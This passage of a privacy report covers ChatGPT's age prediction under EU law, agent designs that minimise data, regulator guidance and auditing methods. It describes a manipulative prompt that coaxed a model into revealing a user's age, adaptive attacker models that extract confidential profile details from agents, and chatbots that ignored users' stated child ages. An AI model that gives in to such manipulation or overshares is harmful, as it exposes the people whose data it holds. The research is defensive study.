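When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teen version. This catches more minors but also flags more adults. If the invented classifier caught 97 of the 100 minors and flagged 180 adults, 65% of the flagged users would be adults. That could still be a reasonable tradeoff if a wrongly flagged adult loses only some role play and some frank content. The tradeoff gets worse as the restrictions grow and as more adults submit a selfie to lift them.

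### The argument for guessing

The case for age prediction can be put in three premises:

1. Minors need protection from some of what ChatGPT offers adults.
2. Asking users their age does not find enough of the minors.
3. Estimating age from usage is the least intrusive method that works.

If all three are true, OpenAI can make a strong case for relying on legitimate interests, the legal basis that Budapest Bank failed to establish. The main European guidance is the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025), which covers every method of establishing age, from asking people how old they are to checking their documents. The Board wants the method to be effective and the least intrusive available. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, welcomed the statement.

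### Do minors need a different service?

In January 2026, OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" with erotic chat, partly because they expected minors to gain access. OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in March. According to Le Recul's *ChatGPT et les ados* (2026), nine American states sued the company in October and November, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe for minors although its protections fail. Oregon, the latest to sue, is seeking at least $2.035 billion.

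But OpenAI could protect minors without knowing who they are by giving everyone the cautious version. Break reminders and crisis hotlines don't harm adults. The company needs to know ages because it also wants, as it said in January, to "treat adults like adults", and some of what adults want is unsuitable for a 14-year-old. The Board accepts age checks for risks of this kind, but it would reject a service that checked everyone's age before showing content suitable for all.

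A narrower design would follow the night trains in the *Mousse* ruling, where the railway could ask only the passengers concerned. ChatGPT could start everyone on the cautious version and check age only when somebody asks for something like sexual role play. This would inconvenience novelists who write about violence, and OpenAI would have to decide which requests require a check. It would also need a real age check, since a question would not stop a teenager who wants the content. Common Sense Media goes further and wants OpenAI to treat every user as a minor until verified. In the invented example, up to 900 adults would then have to prove their age, whereas at most 90 would have a reason to under the classifier.

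It is also unclear how much the teen version protects anyone. Common Sense Media ran the same mental health prompts on teen accounts before and after the August launch. In cases where psychiatrists thought a crisis resource was needed, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds. Both rounds also used teen accounts, so they do not measure what a teenager would gain by being moved from the adult version, which is the benefit that would have to justify inferring age.

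### Does asking fail?

Self-declaration depends on users being honest about their age, and the Board has expressed serious doubts about using it for high-risk services. Common Sense Media's testers opened accounts as 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof of age.

Still, teenagers who give their real age get the teen version without any inference, and others reveal their age later. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats from the accounts registered as 19-year-olds, about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. The testers then wrote that they were 13, and the accounts stayed on the adult version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes a reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of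 growing".

Researchers had found a similar gap in five chatbots, including ChatGPT, shortly before. They ran 1,050 experiments for *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) in December 2025 and January 2026, using prompts written to sound like children aged 5 to 11, with spelling mistakes. When a prompt gave the child's age or school year, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. None blocked the child, although their providers' policies exclude under-13s or, in Google's case, require a parent's consent. Some insisted that the user was not a child while answering in emojis and slang.

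OpenAI could improve its protections and infer less by acting on what users tell it. A message that mentions being 13 may come from a parent asking on a child's behalf or from someone writing a story, so ChatGPT should ask "Are you under 18?" before switching the user to its under-18 experience.

American law gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent when a general service has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13, so a company that notices a child takes on duties it would otherwise avoid. The researchers call the chatbots' behaviour "willful ignorance", and some state laws now treat wilful disregard of a user's age as knowledge. European law creates the opposite pressure, because a company has to justify each inference it makes.

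### Is inference the least intrusive method that works?

The Common Sense Media test is poor evidence that the system never works, because it used a handful of accounts for a week and OpenAI relies partly on patterns over time. A system that needs a month could identify most teenagers and still miss all the testers. Fowler replies that seven days is a long time for a child to go without protection. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure implies that OpenAI's system identified about 88% of minors by the company's own count, but nobody outside the company can check how it counted them.

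A more accurate estimate will probably need more data. When the prompts in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* gave only indirect clues, such as a favourite cartoon, the chatbots' accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. OpenAI already has an account's age and hours of use, which reveal little else about the user, but the topics of chats reveal far more. A teenager's chats may concern her health or sexuality, which Article 9 protects, and software has to process those chats too in order to identify the ones about school. The argument for inference therefore gets weaker as the system reads more, even if its guesses improve.

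The argument would be hard to apply to a phone agent, which has only one call and a voice from which to infer age. On average, the models in HearSay predicted age little better than chance.

| Method | Data it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A stated date of birth | Children can lie |
| Inference from usage | Every user's habits, plus a selfie or ID from adults who appeal | Errors in both directions, and possibly slow |
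| Identity check for all adults | A face or document from each of them | Sensitive data, and it excludes people without papers |
| Age token | One check, with the result kept by the user | Not yet common, and fails on shared devices |

The strongest alternative to age prediction is an age token. The user proves their age once, on their own device or to a third party, and each service then receives only a flag such as "over 18", so it has no need to study the user's habits. The Board recommends considering designs that keep data in users' hands and process it on their devices. For risky cases, it wants providers to offer techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

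A child using a parent's unlocked tablet would pass a token check as an adult, but inference might detect the child from a change in hours and topics. Tokens also depend on companies and governments that OpenAI does not control, although it could accept tokens where they exist. The third premise may therefore hold today in places without tokens but fail once they become available. The Board expects controllers to take account of current technology, so an assessment from January 2026 would not justify the system indefinitely.

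Inference looks better when the alternative is an identity check for every adult. In the invented example, those checks would require face scans or documents from 900 people. Inference would require them from at most 90, but it would also analyse the habits of all 1,000 users. Most people would probably rather have a program analyse when they log on than have a company hold a scan of their passport, even for seven days.

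### Keeping the estimate small

If OpenAI does infer age, it can still limit what it learns. The estimate should cover only one attribute, such as the Board's example of whether a user is "over" or "under" a threshold. ChatGPT's settings are consistent with this, since they show users only such a category. But Persona can pass on an adult's full date of birth, when confirmation that the person is over 18 would be enough.

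The age estimate should also be used only to add protections, never to help anyone sell or persuade. OpenAI uses it to choose protections, and several of the differences between the two versions are easy to defend on that basis, but the difference in advertising is more awkward. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults on the free and Go plans may see advertisements, and teenagers "currently" do not. This protects teenagers, but it also means that OpenAI can earn money from each minor it misses on those plans and loses some for each adult it wrongly flags. There is no evidence that this affects where the company sets its threshold, and publishing error rates for both groups would let outsiders judge.

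OpenAI promises to use the age data it receives only as its privacy policy describes, which is a weak limit because the company writes the policy. Common Sense Media had to go through more than 31 documents to understand how OpenAI handles teenagers' data, and found that OpenAI trains its models on their chats by default. The Board wants technical barriers to reuse as well as promises. OpenAI could build one by having the prediction model tell the rest of ChatGPT only whether to turn the teen version on or off, without a score or reasons.

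Retention is harder to limit, because a prediction that changes over time needs either a usage history or a running score. The Board suggests keeping no record of the data behind an age check once the check is done. OpenAI's help page gives a deletion period for the selfie and the ID but none for the prediction. The company will keep much of the underlying data anyway to run the account, so the useful step is to delete the scores and anything compiled specially to produce them. It should certainly do this once a user has verified her age and the predictions stop.

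The Board wants providers to inform users, in words children can understand, before processing any data to establish age. OpenAI emails users when it moves them to the teen version, after it has already analysed their accounts. It also analyses the accounts of people it takes for adults, who get no such message. One sentence at sign-up would inform both groups: "We use your activity and the topics you discuss to estimate whether you are under 18." The risk that teenagers would use the details to evade the system is a reason to keep the weight of each signal secret. But knowing that topics count would help them little, because they would have to stop asking for things like homework help.

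## Building agents that fetch and infer less

Researchers have built agents in which the part that talks or acts receives only some of the data, a separation that would suit ChatGPT's age model. Most of these designs are for personal assistants, which work for the person whose data they hold. An agent that answers a company's phone works for the company, so parts of these designs need changing before they protect a caller.

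### A minimiser between the agent and the files

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that holds its user's details and answers questions from outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. Ordinarily one model holds all the details and judges each question. Because that model reads the question, a cleverly written one can change its judgement. In one test question, aliens would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed its user's age. In one of the two printed replies, the model replied that revealing it was indeed a small concession.

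AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user states the task.
2. A model called the minimiser reads the task, the vault and the user's privacy rule, and selects the details that the task needs. It never sees the outsider's messages.
3. A second model talks to the outsider and holds only the selected details.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the second model can refer the request to the user.

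A trick may still fool the second model, but that model has nothing more to give away.

The researchers invented 20 people with 26 personal details each and asked about every detail in eight tasks, such as booking a table or preparing for a medical appointment. On the easier questions, an ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the details it should have withheld when outsiders asked plainly, but only 45% when they used tricks. AirGapAgent withheld 97% in both cases. It was less useful, though, supplying 89% of the details the tasks needed, against 99% for the ordinary agent. On the full set of questions, it withheld 93% under attack when answers were multiple-choice and 84% when it answered in its own words. Gemini Ultra also drafted the answer key, which probably raised its scores a little.

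On a clinic's phone line, AirGapAgent's vault would hold the patients' files, and a stranger who claimed to be a hospital doctor and demanded a medication list could get only what the minimiser had released. But AirGapAgent assumes that a trusted user states the task. Here the caller states it, so a dishonest caller's words would reach the minimiser too. To prevent this, the clinic would have to reduce every request to an item on a fixed list, such as "move an appointment", and let the minimiser read only that item.

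### Rewriting requests before they leave

An agent can also pass on too much of what it already has. Suppose a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent may send the weather service the centre's name and full address, although the service needs only the city. A filter that looks only for people's names and phone numbers would miss this.

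*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B on 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls contained at least one personal detail the tool did not need. Instructing the models to share only necessary details, with concrete examples, cut this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. When a user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models told the manager about the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks". These are old models, and newer ones may disclose less.

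ToolMinimize is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It looks for personal details in each tool call, compares them with the tool's description of the inputs it needs, and applies one of four operations:

- Removal deletes an optional field that contains personal details.
- Generalisation makes a value coarser, for instance by replacing a street address with "New York, NY".
- Substitution inserts a dummy value in a valid format, such as an invented email address.
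- Truncation shortens a value, for instance by rounding GPS coordinates.

Li and Xu give each call a privacy cost, the sum of S × E × N over all the personal details in it. S is the detail's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no contract. N is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it does not. In the weather example, the hospital's name adds 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10, which drops to 0 when only the city is left.

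On 307 live tool calls, the program cut the score for unneeded personal details by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. The score makes the program look better than it is, because it covers only the details that the program detects, and the basic version found 44% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. The score also leaves out anything in a field that the tool needs. An email needs a body, so the mention of panic attacks there did not count. An optional step uses GPT-4o to check whether each detail is essential to the task, and this did remove unneeded details from the emails. It takes about 0.8 seconds per tool call, which someone on the phone would hear as a pause.

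When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to the end, 16 gave equivalent results. In the other four, which all involved maps, the program had deleted the address the user wanted to reach.

### Telling an agent which sources to open

ToolMinimize limits what leaves the agent, but not what the agent reads. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether written guidance changes what an agent opens. In one of its 55 invented tasks, an agent booking a ride from an airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, look at a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also holds passport details. All three give the same answer, so the agent gains nothing by opening the account.

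The researchers ran five open-weight models 3,300 times each in every condition and counted the runs in which the agent opened the confidential source at least once.

| Condition | Runs that opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 30% |
| No guidance, urgent request | 30% |
| No guidance, user cannot answer | 45% |
| Instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 29% |
| Label on each source: minimal, low or extreme intrusiveness | 23% |
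| Instruction and labels | 15% |

The instruction alone did almost nothing on average, perhaps because it did not identify which sources were intrusive. The labels identified those sources but gave the models no reason to avoid them. Together, the instruction and labels halved the rate, and cut it from 10% to about 2% for the most cautious model, gpt-oss-120b. Li and Xu's instructions worked much better on GPT-4o, but they contained examples and concerned what to write in a request rather than which source to open.

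Gpt-oss-120b was cautious mainly because it consulted only the user in 58% of runs. When nobody could answer, it opened the confidential source in 42% of runs, about as often as the other models. A phone agent that looks up a caller's file before she speaks also has nobody to ask. The researchers did not test whether the labels still help when the user is unavailable.

Even with both kinds of guidance, the agent opened an account the task did not require in about one run in seven. An operator who knows the task in advance can leave the confidential source off the agent's list. Guidance is more useful for general assistants, whose next task might need the travel account.

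### Permissions that users set

A user can also set the limits herself. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes settings that cover an agent's whole time with a user. She could decide whether the agent may be present, what it may collect, what may happen to the data afterwards, whether the agent may stay when the task is over, and which decisions it may make alone. By default, the agent could use only the data her task needs, and she would have to explicitly allow anything more.

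In October 2026, researchers audited 30 AI products from 18 companies, using the companies' own documents. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising, and six of 30 let them refuse human review. Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, and Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. The documents gave the default for only 40% of the settings.

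The team also built eight prototypes in which each request carries the user's preferences from one agent or tool to the next. In one, an assistant polishes an email about a pay rise. The user deletes a sentence about treatment costs and pauses for 42 seconds over the salary. If she has set no preferences, the system keeps the draft, the record of her editing, and whatever it inferred from both. Setting preferences stops it from keeping any of this, and she receives the same email.

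Another prototype handles eight ordinary web searches on subjects such as diabetes medicine and food benefits. The software still infers facts about the user's health and finances, but a check stops it from saving them to a profile. A third sends requests with a privacy preference to eight publishers. Publishers that respect the preference stop logging the calls, but the AI provider's own log hardly changes. If an agent runs in the cloud, the user also has to trust the company's promise to delete her data.

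Only users with accounts have these controls. The mother who rings a dental practice has no settings page, and neither does her husband in the background, so someone else, usually the practice, has to choose the defaults for them.

### Do agents need rich context?

The usual objection to limiting what agents fetch and infer is that they work better when they know more. Some people the ICO consulted favoured giving agents wide access from the start, because context helps them learn and personalise. Others preferred to widen access gradually as an agent proved reliable.

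Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, put the objection to a test. They took messages that people had sent to chatbots, along with medical and legal exam questions, 533 in all. Each contained personal details, and software could keep a detail, generalise it ("a city in the U.S.") or delete it and leave a placeholder. They define the least disclosure that keeps an answer useful as the solution of

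maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) over a, subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here x is the message, a is the list of choices for its details, and τ(x; a) is the message with those choices applied. F is the model that answers. R replaces each placeholder in the answer with the original detail, so a letter addressed to a placeholder ends up with the right name. γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The solution is the most private version of the message that still gets an answer of at least that quality.

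Each detail in a message can be kept, generalised or deleted, so a message with five details has 3⁵, or 243, possible versions. The search first tries deleting and generalising each detail on its own, and always keeps a detail if both changes spoil the answer. It then starts with as many deletions as possible. If the answer fails, it relaxes one detail by one step, from deleted to generalised or from generalised to kept, and tries the most private remaining version next, until an answer passes. A small model trained to compare versions decides which is more private. It matched human judgements 71% of the time, and 89% where at least four in five people agreed.

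For GPT-5, the search could delete 86% of the personal details in the chatbot messages and generalise another 9%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it could delete 19% and had to keep 70%. On the exam questions, it had to keep 1% of the details unchanged for GPT-4.1.

Zhou and colleagues do not know why stronger models can manage with less information. A likely reason is that these models have learned more about the world and handle gaps better, whereas a placeholder may be enough to disrupt a tiny model. Another possibility is that they have memorized the answers to public exam questions, which the researchers warn may have affected the results. Memorization would not explain the results on ordinary chatbot messages as well.

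A capable agent often does not need personal details that seem helpful. This undermines the case for giving an agent everything in advance, but the evidence is weaker for long tasks because the study used single messages. Personalisation is different, since an agent can't remember that a user is vegetarian without keeping that fact.

Finding the minimum without a search is harder. When the researchers asked models to choose in one pass what to keep, generalise or delete, most choices revealed more than the minimum found for GPT-5. The models tended to generalise details they could have deleted, even when told that deletion protects better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may not know which information they need. A model can judge whether a detail looks relevant, but it has to try answering without the detail to find out whether the answer changes.

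The trial itself is not a safeguard, because for open requests the search compares each answer with the model's answer to the full message, so the model has already seen everything. The trial is useful as a benchmark. AirGapAgent's minimiser has to predict what a task needs, which the models did badly here, so it may well release more than necessary.

### Controlling the inference itself

Deleting details works reasonably well against attempts to recover them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, two other models correctly guessed 3% to 8% of deleted details and 6% to 15% of generalised ones. But minimisation does not prevent new inferences from the data that remain. For example, an email asking a manager for sick leave has to mention sickness, and a request to move an appointment at a cancer clinic has to go to that clinic.

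In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a further control on inferences a model has already made. They based it on sessions with 18 regular ChatGPT users, who loaded their chat histories into a tool called the Reflective Layer. The tool extracted facts from their messages, drew inferences from the facts, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants each rated six inferences they chose and six the tool ranked as most sensitive, except for one person who had only eleven, making 215 in all.

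On average, participants were curious rather than upset and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was 1.7 for the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising. Accurate inferences were not always welcome, and participants saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 they rated accurate. Comfort depended most on who would use the inference, averaging 3.8 when ChatGPT's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf.

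The participants were mostly young and used to AI, and the tool's inferences were not necessarily ones that ChatGPT would make. The participants had also volunteered to look at its inferences, with the evidence in front of them. A caller who learned that a phone agent had guessed her income would not have been prepared like this, so the low scores for surprising inferences are probably the better guide to how she would feel.

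Monteiro and colleagues want users to be able to act at three points:

- When a system generates an inference, it shows the user the messages behind it, and she accepts or rejects it before the system uses it.
- While the system retains an inference, she can correct it, restrict its use or let it expire.
- Before the system passes an inference on, she approves each recipient and purpose.

This suits someone with an account and some patience. The researchers recognise that reviewing every inference would be tiring. A caller cannot do it at all, so the operator has to apply the control at the first point, by not running the analysis. If the software computes a mood score and then discards it, as the web search prototype does with its inferences, it has still assessed the caller's mood.

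### What two regulators say about memory and access

In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, guidance for organisations that use agents. It lists measures for an agent's memory: dividing it into compartments, filtering it, setting strict retention periods, keeping logs selectively, and turning storage off. Compartments should stop what an agent learned in one task from appearing in another. The AEPD classes a lack of compartments and excessive retention as threats from authorised processing, so they can cause harm in ordinary use, without an attacker.

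The AEPD wants organisations to set policies on which of their data an agent may reach, catalogue those data, including unstructured sources, and filter data streams. It also recommends approved lists of services and strict formats for the values that an agent sends to its tools. ToolMinimize's rewriting is one way to control those values. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent often changes the processing enough that the organisation must reassess its compliance. For example, an assessment that a clinic wrote for human receptionists would not cover the agent that replaces them.

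The UK ICO's January 2026 report, *Data protection and privacy risks*, deals more with inference. It warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. The ICO says they should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It compares this limit to least privilege, the security rule that each user or program gets only the access its job requires. It also suggests that an agent could ask a person for permission before it reads personal information.

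The ICO points out that an agent may infer special category data while pursuing an unrelated goal. An organisation should check for this in advance. If the agent could make such inferences, the organisation must either restrict the agent's ability to do so, or have a legal basis and an Article 9 exception and tell people about the possibility. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will often work unless people have a real choice, for example because the service also runs properly without such data.

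The ICO's concern about agent memory is accuracy. An error in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions, and the agent may copy it into databases or send it to other agents. For example, a phone agent might note that a 34-year-old with a cold is "elderly, anxious." Correcting an error may only require resetting some preferences, or it may require changing the model.

Neither regulator sets numerical limits on what an agent may fetch or how long it may remember. The ICO admits that it is unclear which technical measures will let agents reach their goals while processing data properly.

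### An illustration: a skin clinic's phone agent

This invented example combines the designs above with the rules on notice, necessity and consent from the earlier cases. A patient calls a skin clinic to move a check-up, and the clinic's agent answers, "This is an AI assistant for Hill Street Skin Clinic. It writes down what you say to deal with your request. Press 0 for a person."

| Stage | What the agent may process | What stays closed | How the clinic enforces it |
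|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | The incoming number, to connect the call; the loudness of the line, so that she can interrupt | Her words, her file, any recording | Speech recognition and file access stay off until the greeting ends |
| After disclosure | Her words as text; the sound only until the text exists | Her file; estimates of age, mood or health from her voice | The conversation model receives text only and has no tool for opening files |
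| After she asks to move the appointment | Her name and date of birth; the appointment's date, length and doctor; free slots | Diagnosis, notes, photographs, relatives' files | A fixed table links each kind of request to the fields it needs |
| After explicit consent to a voiceprint | A few recordings and the template made from them | Any other use of the recordings, including training | A separate store, and automatic deletion if she withdraws |

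The table sets design limits and does not restate the law. In the first stage, the agent processes sound without working out what anyone is saying, like a smart speaker waiting for its wake word. An appointment at a skin clinic is already health data, so in the third stage the clinic relies on the exception for medical care under a duty of secrecy. It needs the patient's explicit consent only for the voiceprint, and she can refuse that and still get her appointment.

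Suppose she says, "I need to come in sooner than Thursday. They took a mole off, and my mother died of melanoma." The agent reduces this to "move appointment, earlier" and fetches the fields in the third row. Her mother's illness is in the transcript, which the clinic deletes after the call. The doctor might want to know about it, so the agent asks the caller whether she wants to leave a note. If the clinic sends reminders through an outside company, a rewriting step shortens "Follow-up after mole removal" to "Appointment, Friday 9:40".

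This has drawbacks for the clinic. The agent could have saved ten seconds by finding her file from her phone number, though her husband might use the same number. If she says the wound is bleeding, the agent will transfer her directly to a person, because "urgent" is on its list of requests. But it will miss fear in her voice, which a human receptionist might have noticed. A clinic that wanted software to listen for distress at night would have to justify that separately.

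### Where the designs are weak

AirGapAgent protects the vault from outsiders, but its minimiser still reads the whole vault for every task. If the clinic's supplier runs both models on its own servers, the supplier can receive the whole file even when the conversation model gets only part of it. ToolMinimize's extra check also sends the questionable details to another company, because it uses GPT-4o. The clinic could run a small minimiser on its own computers, but no model that Zhou and colleagues tested was good at predicting the minimum information a task needs. Bagdasarian and colleagues rejected fixed tables of what each task needs for general assistants, because nobody can list every task in advance. But a clinic's agent handles perhaps a dozen kinds of request, so it can use a table and needs no model to read the file first.

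The operator also writes the purpose. If that purpose is "to tailor our service to each caller", a minimiser will pass on a caller's age and history, because both fit it. Kochar and colleagues want to tie necessity to the task the user authorised instead of the company's stated purpose. This works better for a personal assistant than for a clinic, where the caller makes a request but the clinic decides which fields it requires. ToolMinimize has a similar weakness, because it relies on the tool's maker to describe which fields are necessary. It flags tools that describe every field as necessary, but this catches only the crudest abuse. Minimisation software can therefore enforce a narrow purpose, but it cannot require the operator to choose one, as the Court did in *Mousse*.

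Even an honest operator will have trouble saying what a task requires, a difficulty Kochar and colleagues call the semantic boundary problem. When Bagdasarian and colleagues told the minimiser that the task was to answer a pharmacist's questions while booking a flu jab, AirGapAgent withheld nearly all the private details. When they gave it only the general area of the task, it withheld 57%. Their answer key also includes the debatable judgement that it is appropriate to tell a recruiter about one's holiday preferences, on the reasoning that employers need to plan shifts.

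The skin clinic will meet the same problem when a caller says that her mole "looks different" and asks whether she should come sooner. Someone has to decide whether this is a booking, which doesn't require her notes, or a medical question, which does. The agent can ask her or pass the call to a nurse, and either is better than opening the notes in case they help. At night there may be no nurse. The models in PrivacySkills opened confidential sources more often when they had nobody to ask. The clinic's agent should instead keep the notes closed by default when nobody can answer, much as the agent in Kochar and colleagues' travel prototype declines if the user cannot answer. It could offer the caller the first appointment of the day or the number of an out-of-hours service. Audits of the finished agent should check whether it does this.

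## Checking that an agent holds back

The skin clinic can promise that its agent does not open a caller's notes, but the caller cannot see whether that is true. To check the promise, an auditor would need to test separately whether the agent recorded, fetched, inferred or kept more than it should, because an agent could pass three of these tests and fail the fourth.

| Claim | Tests that could prove it false | What a clean result leaves open |
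|---|---|---|
| It did not record | Measuring the network traffic from a device | Speech that the device turned into text first |
| It did not fetch | Logs of tool calls; simulated callers who try to draw data out | Lookups outside the log; data the agent fetched but never mentioned |
| It did not infer | Matched pairs of callers; probes of the model | Inferences with no visible effect; signals the probe missed |
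| It did not keep | Proof of which software the server runs | Copies held by anyone outside that server |

### Watching what a device sends

A device that passes recordings to its maker has to send them over a network, and the network's owner can watch the traffic. The Markup's *We Tested Kids' Smart Toys for Privacy. Here's How You Can Too* (2024) shows parents how. They run a standalone program on a computer and route their phone's Wi-Fi traffic through it. The program lists what all the phone's apps send together, so parents have to close the other apps to find the toy's traffic.

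Professional audits work in much the same way. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) analysed the network traffic of ten popular AI assistants that people install in their browsers. Nine generated their answers on a company's servers, so they had to send the pages people were reading there. One, Merlin, also sent what people typed into web forms, including a social security number entered on the US tax agency's site. The researchers then let each assistant see clues to a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, and asked questions whose answers might depend on them. Four assistants showed signs of profiling users on all five.

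Network traffic can also expose what data a company stores. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, in February 2026 staff of two US senators captured the communications of a Miko 3, a robot that talks with children. They found that the maker had left what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies since December 2025 open for anyone to download.

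A test that finds no improper recording is weaker evidence than one that finds some. Dubois and colleagues replayed television dialogue to smart speakers, mostly 12 times, and most of the mistaken activations showed up in fewer than a quarter of the runs. An auditor who played each episode once would have missed many of them. Results also depend on the material. Consumer Reports' *Measuring and Protecting Consumer IoT Privacy at Scale* found that speakers recorded by mistake much less often than they had a year earlier, but that clearly read sentences set them off less often than sitcoms did.

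Encryption also makes auditing harder, because an auditor who cannot read the traffic has to judge it by its size. A minute of uncompressed speech takes up about 1.9 megabytes, but a 150-word transcript of it takes up less than one kilobyte. A device that did its own transcription could send a whole day of conversation in less space than a photograph, and an auditor watching the volume would not notice.

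Inspecting network traffic is of little use for checking a phone agent. The caller's voice has to reach the operator's server, so the traffic looks the same whether the server deletes the audio or stores it.

### Proving which software a server runs

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why an ordinary promise not to log data is so hard to check. Researchers can't see the software on a company's servers, and an update or an engineer chasing a fault may start logging without anyone outside finding out. Apple's answer, announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, relies on remote attestation, a procedure by which a server proves what software it is running before it receives any data:

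1. Apple puts a digital fingerprint of every software release in a public log. It can add entries, but cannot remove one without detection.
2. Each server has a security chip that holds its secret keys and prevents anyone from copying them. The server runs only code that Apple has signed.
3. The user's phone checks the server's certificate and compares the fingerprint of its software with the log.
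4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.
5. The server answers and deletes the request. It has no general logging tool and no remote login for engineers, and it discards the keys to its own storage at every restart.
6. Outside researchers download the published software and look for anything that would keep or leak data.

The first four steps show only that the server runs a particular program. The claim about keeping data depends on the sixth step, in which someone reads that program. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so phones may temporarily accept software that no outsider has examined.

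Users also have to trust Apple's hardware and certificates. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, cautions that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the scheme can guarantee. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that at least two independent vendors will vouch for any component that could leak data if compromised. That would make a forged server harder to pass off as genuine. However, Apple still decides which software its phones accept, and it was phasing in the full protections over the summer.

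Attestation alone does not stop a server from inferring things while it handles a request. The third step also needs a device at the user's end, and the mother who rings the dental practice has only a phone line. The practice could check for her and send calls only to a supplier's server that proves it runs a published version with no recording function. She would then have to trust the practice but not the supplier.

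### Trying to make an agent talk

Logs of tool calls are the most direct evidence of what an agent fetched. PrivacySkills used them to count the sources an agent opened. An auditor should take the log from the system that holds the files, since an agent's own record may leave out a route that nobody thought to monitor.

An outsider without access to the log can still test an agent by talking to it. If the agent reveals something that its task did not require, it must have had that information. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) automated this kind of test in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, also known as *Beyond Jailbreaking*. They gave an agent a task, such as answering an insurer's questions about a patient or arranging a job interview, and a private profile with each item labelled as allowed or forbidden to disclose. A second model played the other person in the conversation and tried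 to extract one forbidden item, revising its plan after each reply, for up to 100 turns. A third model, which was given the secret, checked for leaks.

In one conversation the attacker asked about "risk factors" and then mentioned new guidelines on genetic testing. The agent replied that a relative on the mother's side had died early of a heart attack. Each test used 20 invented people, and the table shows the percentage whose secret came out.

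| Attacker | Family medical history | Confidential meetings | Other job interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, one question at a time | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier method, whole conversation | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive, planning several steps ahead | 65 | 35 | 55 |
| Adaptive, planning one step at a time | 75 | 45 | 55 |

An auditor who used only the earlier methods would have passed the interview agent. The planning method's success rate on family history rose from 65% to 90% when the attacker was a larger model, so an agent that passes today may fail against next year's models. Ordinary conversations lasted two to five turns and leaked nothing.

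Some leaks were indirect. One agent never named a diagnosis but mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly concluded that the patient had depression. In a test on mental health, the attacker guessed confidently and correctly for 70% of the patients, but it guessed wrongly for every patient who had no mental health condition.

These agents held the whole profile from the start, so the test measured what they disclosed. An agent that opened a patient's notes but disclosed nothing from them would pass. A leak can show that an agent fetched something, but only the logs can support a claim that it did not.

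### Same words, different voice

An inference may leave no trace in the traffic or the logs. An auditor can look for its effects by giving an agent the same words twice, changing only the speaker, and comparing how it treats the two speakers. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers played recordings in two languages or dialects and asked listeners to judge the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted it to language models, using texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extended it to 260 sentences in four varieties of English, two of them Nigerian, and to decisions about housing.

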